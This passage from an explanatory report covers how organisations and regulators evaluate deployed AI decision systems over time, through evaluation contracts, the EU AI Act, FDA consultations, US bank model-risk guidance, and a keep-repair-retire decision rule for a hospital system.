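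Lin and colleagues' main remedy is an "evaluation contract", a written statement of what a claim rests on, which the evaluator prepares before using operational data as evidence. It covers five things:

- the ability the claim is about, and why the measured outcome represents it
- the number of opportunities for the event to happen, such as miles or patients
- the people and conditions the claim applies to
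- how staff or software record and classify events
- who has access to the data, who chose the comparison and how independent the evaluators are

The evaluator starts with the claim and works out which data it needs, rather than starting with the available logs. Lin and colleagues also want organisations to plan this before launch, because missing information about exposure or failures may be impossible to recover later. They recommend openness about methods, outside audits, controlled access to the data and independent replication where possible, rather than excluding operators, since a rigorous evaluation is often impossible without them.

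The contract is a sensible checklist, but it is only a concept so far, and disclosure doesn't remove the operator's interest in the result. A company can choose a flattering comparison and describe it accurately. Replication and controlled access are more useful remedies, because an outsider who can work with the individual records can try a different comparison and see whether the result holds. The records don't have to leave the hospital, since outside researchers can analyse them on its computers with the names removed.

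For most services, it is probably best to divide the evaluation among three parties. An employee from outside the team that bought or uses the system runs the evaluation and reports to the board. A registry or university approves the plan and reruns the main analysis. Representatives of the people affected vote on how much each kind of error counts. An auditor can take the place of the registry or university, but someone other than the managers responsible for the system should choose the auditor, and the fee should not depend on the result.

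### The EU's AI Act

The law could require such an arrangement. The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to a general law on the subject. It sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring, welfare and medicine.

Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, an organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system according to the developer's instructions, suspend use if a serious risk appears, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in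 use.

None of the three articles specifically requires a test of unaided performance or a comparison without the system. A hospital could presumably meet the competence requirement with a training course on the software. Article 72 leaves long-term monitoring to the developer, who has the strongest interest in the result. This monitoring is meant to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, not whether patients or applicants are better off. Six months of logs are of little use for an evaluation after ten years, so an organisation planning one has to keep its logs much longer, within the limits of privacy law.

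These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including many medical devices.

### The FDA's questions

The US Food and Drug Administration has so far asked how people measure AI devices in use, without setting new rules. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), it acknowledged that many devices are tested mainly on past cases or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing hospital. It asked which measures people use, where they get their data, how they balance expert review with automated monitoring, and what prompts them to investigate further.

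One question was about how clinicians' use of a device affects its performance over time. None covered how the device changes what clinicians can do unaided, or how patients treated with it compare with patients treated without it. The comment period ended on 1 December 2025. The request was neither guidance nor a proposal for new policy.

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. It outlines a way to assess them that resembles how doctors are trained and tested, starting with benchmarks and moving on to evidence from clinical conditions. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists shadow deployment among the possible sources of that evidence. In a shadow deployment, the software processes live cases but nobody acts on its output. A hospital that recorded its clinicians' decisions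 during this period would have a baseline of unaided performance, which most evaluators later lack.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That would make later evaluations much more important. Monitoring for drift can detect changes in a device's performance, but it can't determine whether patients would do better without the device. If the FDA approves devices before anyone knows whether patients would do better without them, it should require a comparison soon after launch, while some hospitals still don't have the device.

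The paper creates no requirements and isn't even draft guidance. Comments were due by 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500, whose advice varied widely.

### Effective challenge in American banks

Bank supervisors at the Federal Reserve and OCC based their 2011 guidance on "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. Effective challenge depends on the evaluators' incentives, competence and influence.

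To give reviewers the right incentives, the bank should generally choose people who neither build nor use the model, and it can tie their pay to the quality of their reviews. Reviewers need technical skill and familiarity with the business. They also need explicit authority to challenge developers and users, and a superior with enough standing to get problems fixed. To judge their influence, the supervisors suggested looking for cases in which a bank had changed a model because of a review. A hospital could apply the same test to its own evaluator.

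The 2011 guidance also told banks to review every model at least once a year and to analyse overrides, the cases where staff reject the model's output. If overrides consistently improve results, the model probably needs revision. This is the closest the guidance comes to comparing people with the model. However, lenders can check only the overrides that led to a loan, because refused applicants have no loan to repay.

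Long-term evaluation should test whether loan officers can judge an application unaided and how the bank would do if they decided without a model. The guidance doesn't explicitly require either test. Reviewers need to understand models, and the guidance recommends comparing a model's predictions with actual outcomes and with other models' estimates, but neither comparison covers decisions officers make without a model.

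In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge, including the need for expertise, independence and standing within the bank. But it lets each bank decide how often to validate its models, and its monitoring section doesn't mention overrides. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank simply for not following it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

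The new guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). It could therefore stop applying if a bank replaced its statistical credit model with a language model, although the agencies still expect banks to choose suitable controls for such systems. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June, citing unnamed sources, that supervisors were using existing frameworks, including model risk management, to assess banks' AI.

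In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework that does cover these systems, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the US government's new term for AI. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that for higher-risk uses, examiners may consider whether the people overseeing a system have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. An examiner could reasonably take "practical ability" to include unaided competence, since someone who can't judge a loan without the system can't sensibly overrule it. But the phrase could equally mean having a working stop button. The framework sets no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves.

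### How many organisations evaluate their systems

With so little legal pressure to evaluate, organisations largely decide for themselves whether to do it. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025). About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated them for bias.

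The shares may have risen since 2023, but they overstate how many hospitals do the kind of evaluation an older system needs. A hospital could be counted for checking a model's accuracy once, even if it never looked at whether its doctors made better decisions. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to evaluate their models, which suggests money is part of the problem. Comparable figures for welfare offices, lenders and recruiters are hard to find.

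### Data, money and the right to publish

An evaluator needs the record of each case, because a supplier's dashboard shows only the totals the supplier has chosen. Each record should include the system's score and version, whether the decision-maker saw the output, what they decided and what happened afterwards. The records should also cover cases the system didn't flag. The organisation should write this access into the purchase contract, along with the right to keep the records after the contract ends.

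The evaluator also needs the right to withhold the system's output in a random sample of cases, subject to ethical approval where people could be harmed. The contract should require the supplier to keep calculating and storing scores for those cases. If the managers who bought the system can veto every such test, the organisation may never get a fair comparison of decisions made with and without it.

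Evaluation is easy to cut because the service runs just as well without it for a while. When the organisation buys the system, it should therefore set aside money to evaluate it for as long as the contract lasts, and only the board should be able to reduce that amount. A hospital might need about three-quarters of a post in total, made up of half a post for a data manager, a tenth for an outside statistician and its sixth for a shared panel. A small clinic can't afford that, so clinics with the same system should evaluate it together.

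The evaluator should be free to publish the results whatever they are. Suppose 20 hospitals each test a system that makes no difference, using the usual 5% significance level. There is about a 40% chance that at least one of them finds a significant benefit by luck. If only that hospital publishes, others will buy the system because of a chance result. The supplier can have a month to point out factual errors but shouldn't be able to stop or delay publication. The published report should leave out personal details and the secret anchor cases.

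### A rule for keeping, repairing or retiring the system

The board should decide before the evaluation what it will do about each possible result. Suppose the hospital whose system cut complications from 8.5% to 6.5% decides that the system has to prevent at least one complication per 100 patients to be worth its cost and its false alarms. It compares patients with and without the system, calculates a 95% confidence interval for the number of complications prevented per 100 patients, and follows the first row that fits:

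| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The whole interval is below 0, so the system causes complications | Stop using it and investigate |
| The whole interval is below 1, and the evaluator has found a cause that someone can fix | Repair it by a set date and test it again |
| The whole interval is below 1, and there is no such cause or a repair has failed | Retire it |
| The interval includes 1 | Collect more data for a fixed period, then follow a default chosen in advance |
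| The whole interval is above 1 | Keep it until the next scheduled evaluation |

If the hospital studies the 2,700 patients per group calculated earlier and finds the expected two complications prevented per 100 patients, the interval would run from 0.6 to 3.4. The hospital could then be fairly confident that the system helps, but not that it helps enough. It would need about 10,900 patients per group for an 80% chance of an interval entirely above 1. If the system has no effect on unflagged patients, the hospital could compare only the flagged ones, which reduces the number needed to about 3,100 per group, of whom about 310 would be flagged.

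Many evaluations will be smaller than that, so it matters what the default decision is when the results are inconclusive. Without a default, the supplier and the system's critics can each correctly say that the other side hasn't proved its case. Retirement is a reasonable default for an expensive system with many false alarms. If staff can no longer do the work well without the system, a safer default is to keep it while they retrain.

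A system can also pass because its users have lost skill. In the invented example of repeated use, suppose the system must add 12 percentage points to pass. It would pass if the evaluator used the 16-point gain among experienced users, but fail if the evaluator used the 10-point gain over never having had the system. The evaluator should therefore report how well users perform without the system alongside its benefit. If the system passes only because its users have become dependent on it, the board has to choose between paying to restore their skills and accepting the dependence.

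A repair might be new software, a different threshold, better training or a limit on which cases the system handles. For software changes, the Federal Reserve and OCC recommended in 2011 that banks test the original and adjusted models against the same outcomes. If the adjusted model does no better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the original.

An organisation that retires a system can keep some of what came with it, such as AAPHelp's paper form. Unless the system is doing harm, the organisation should retrain its staff before switching it off. The accounting firm retrained its staff only afterwards. Withdrawing the system from different teams on randomly chosen dates would also allow a final comparison between teams with and without it.

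The evaluator should report which row of the table applies, and the board should carry out the decision. If the board decides otherwise, it should publish its reasons alongside the results.
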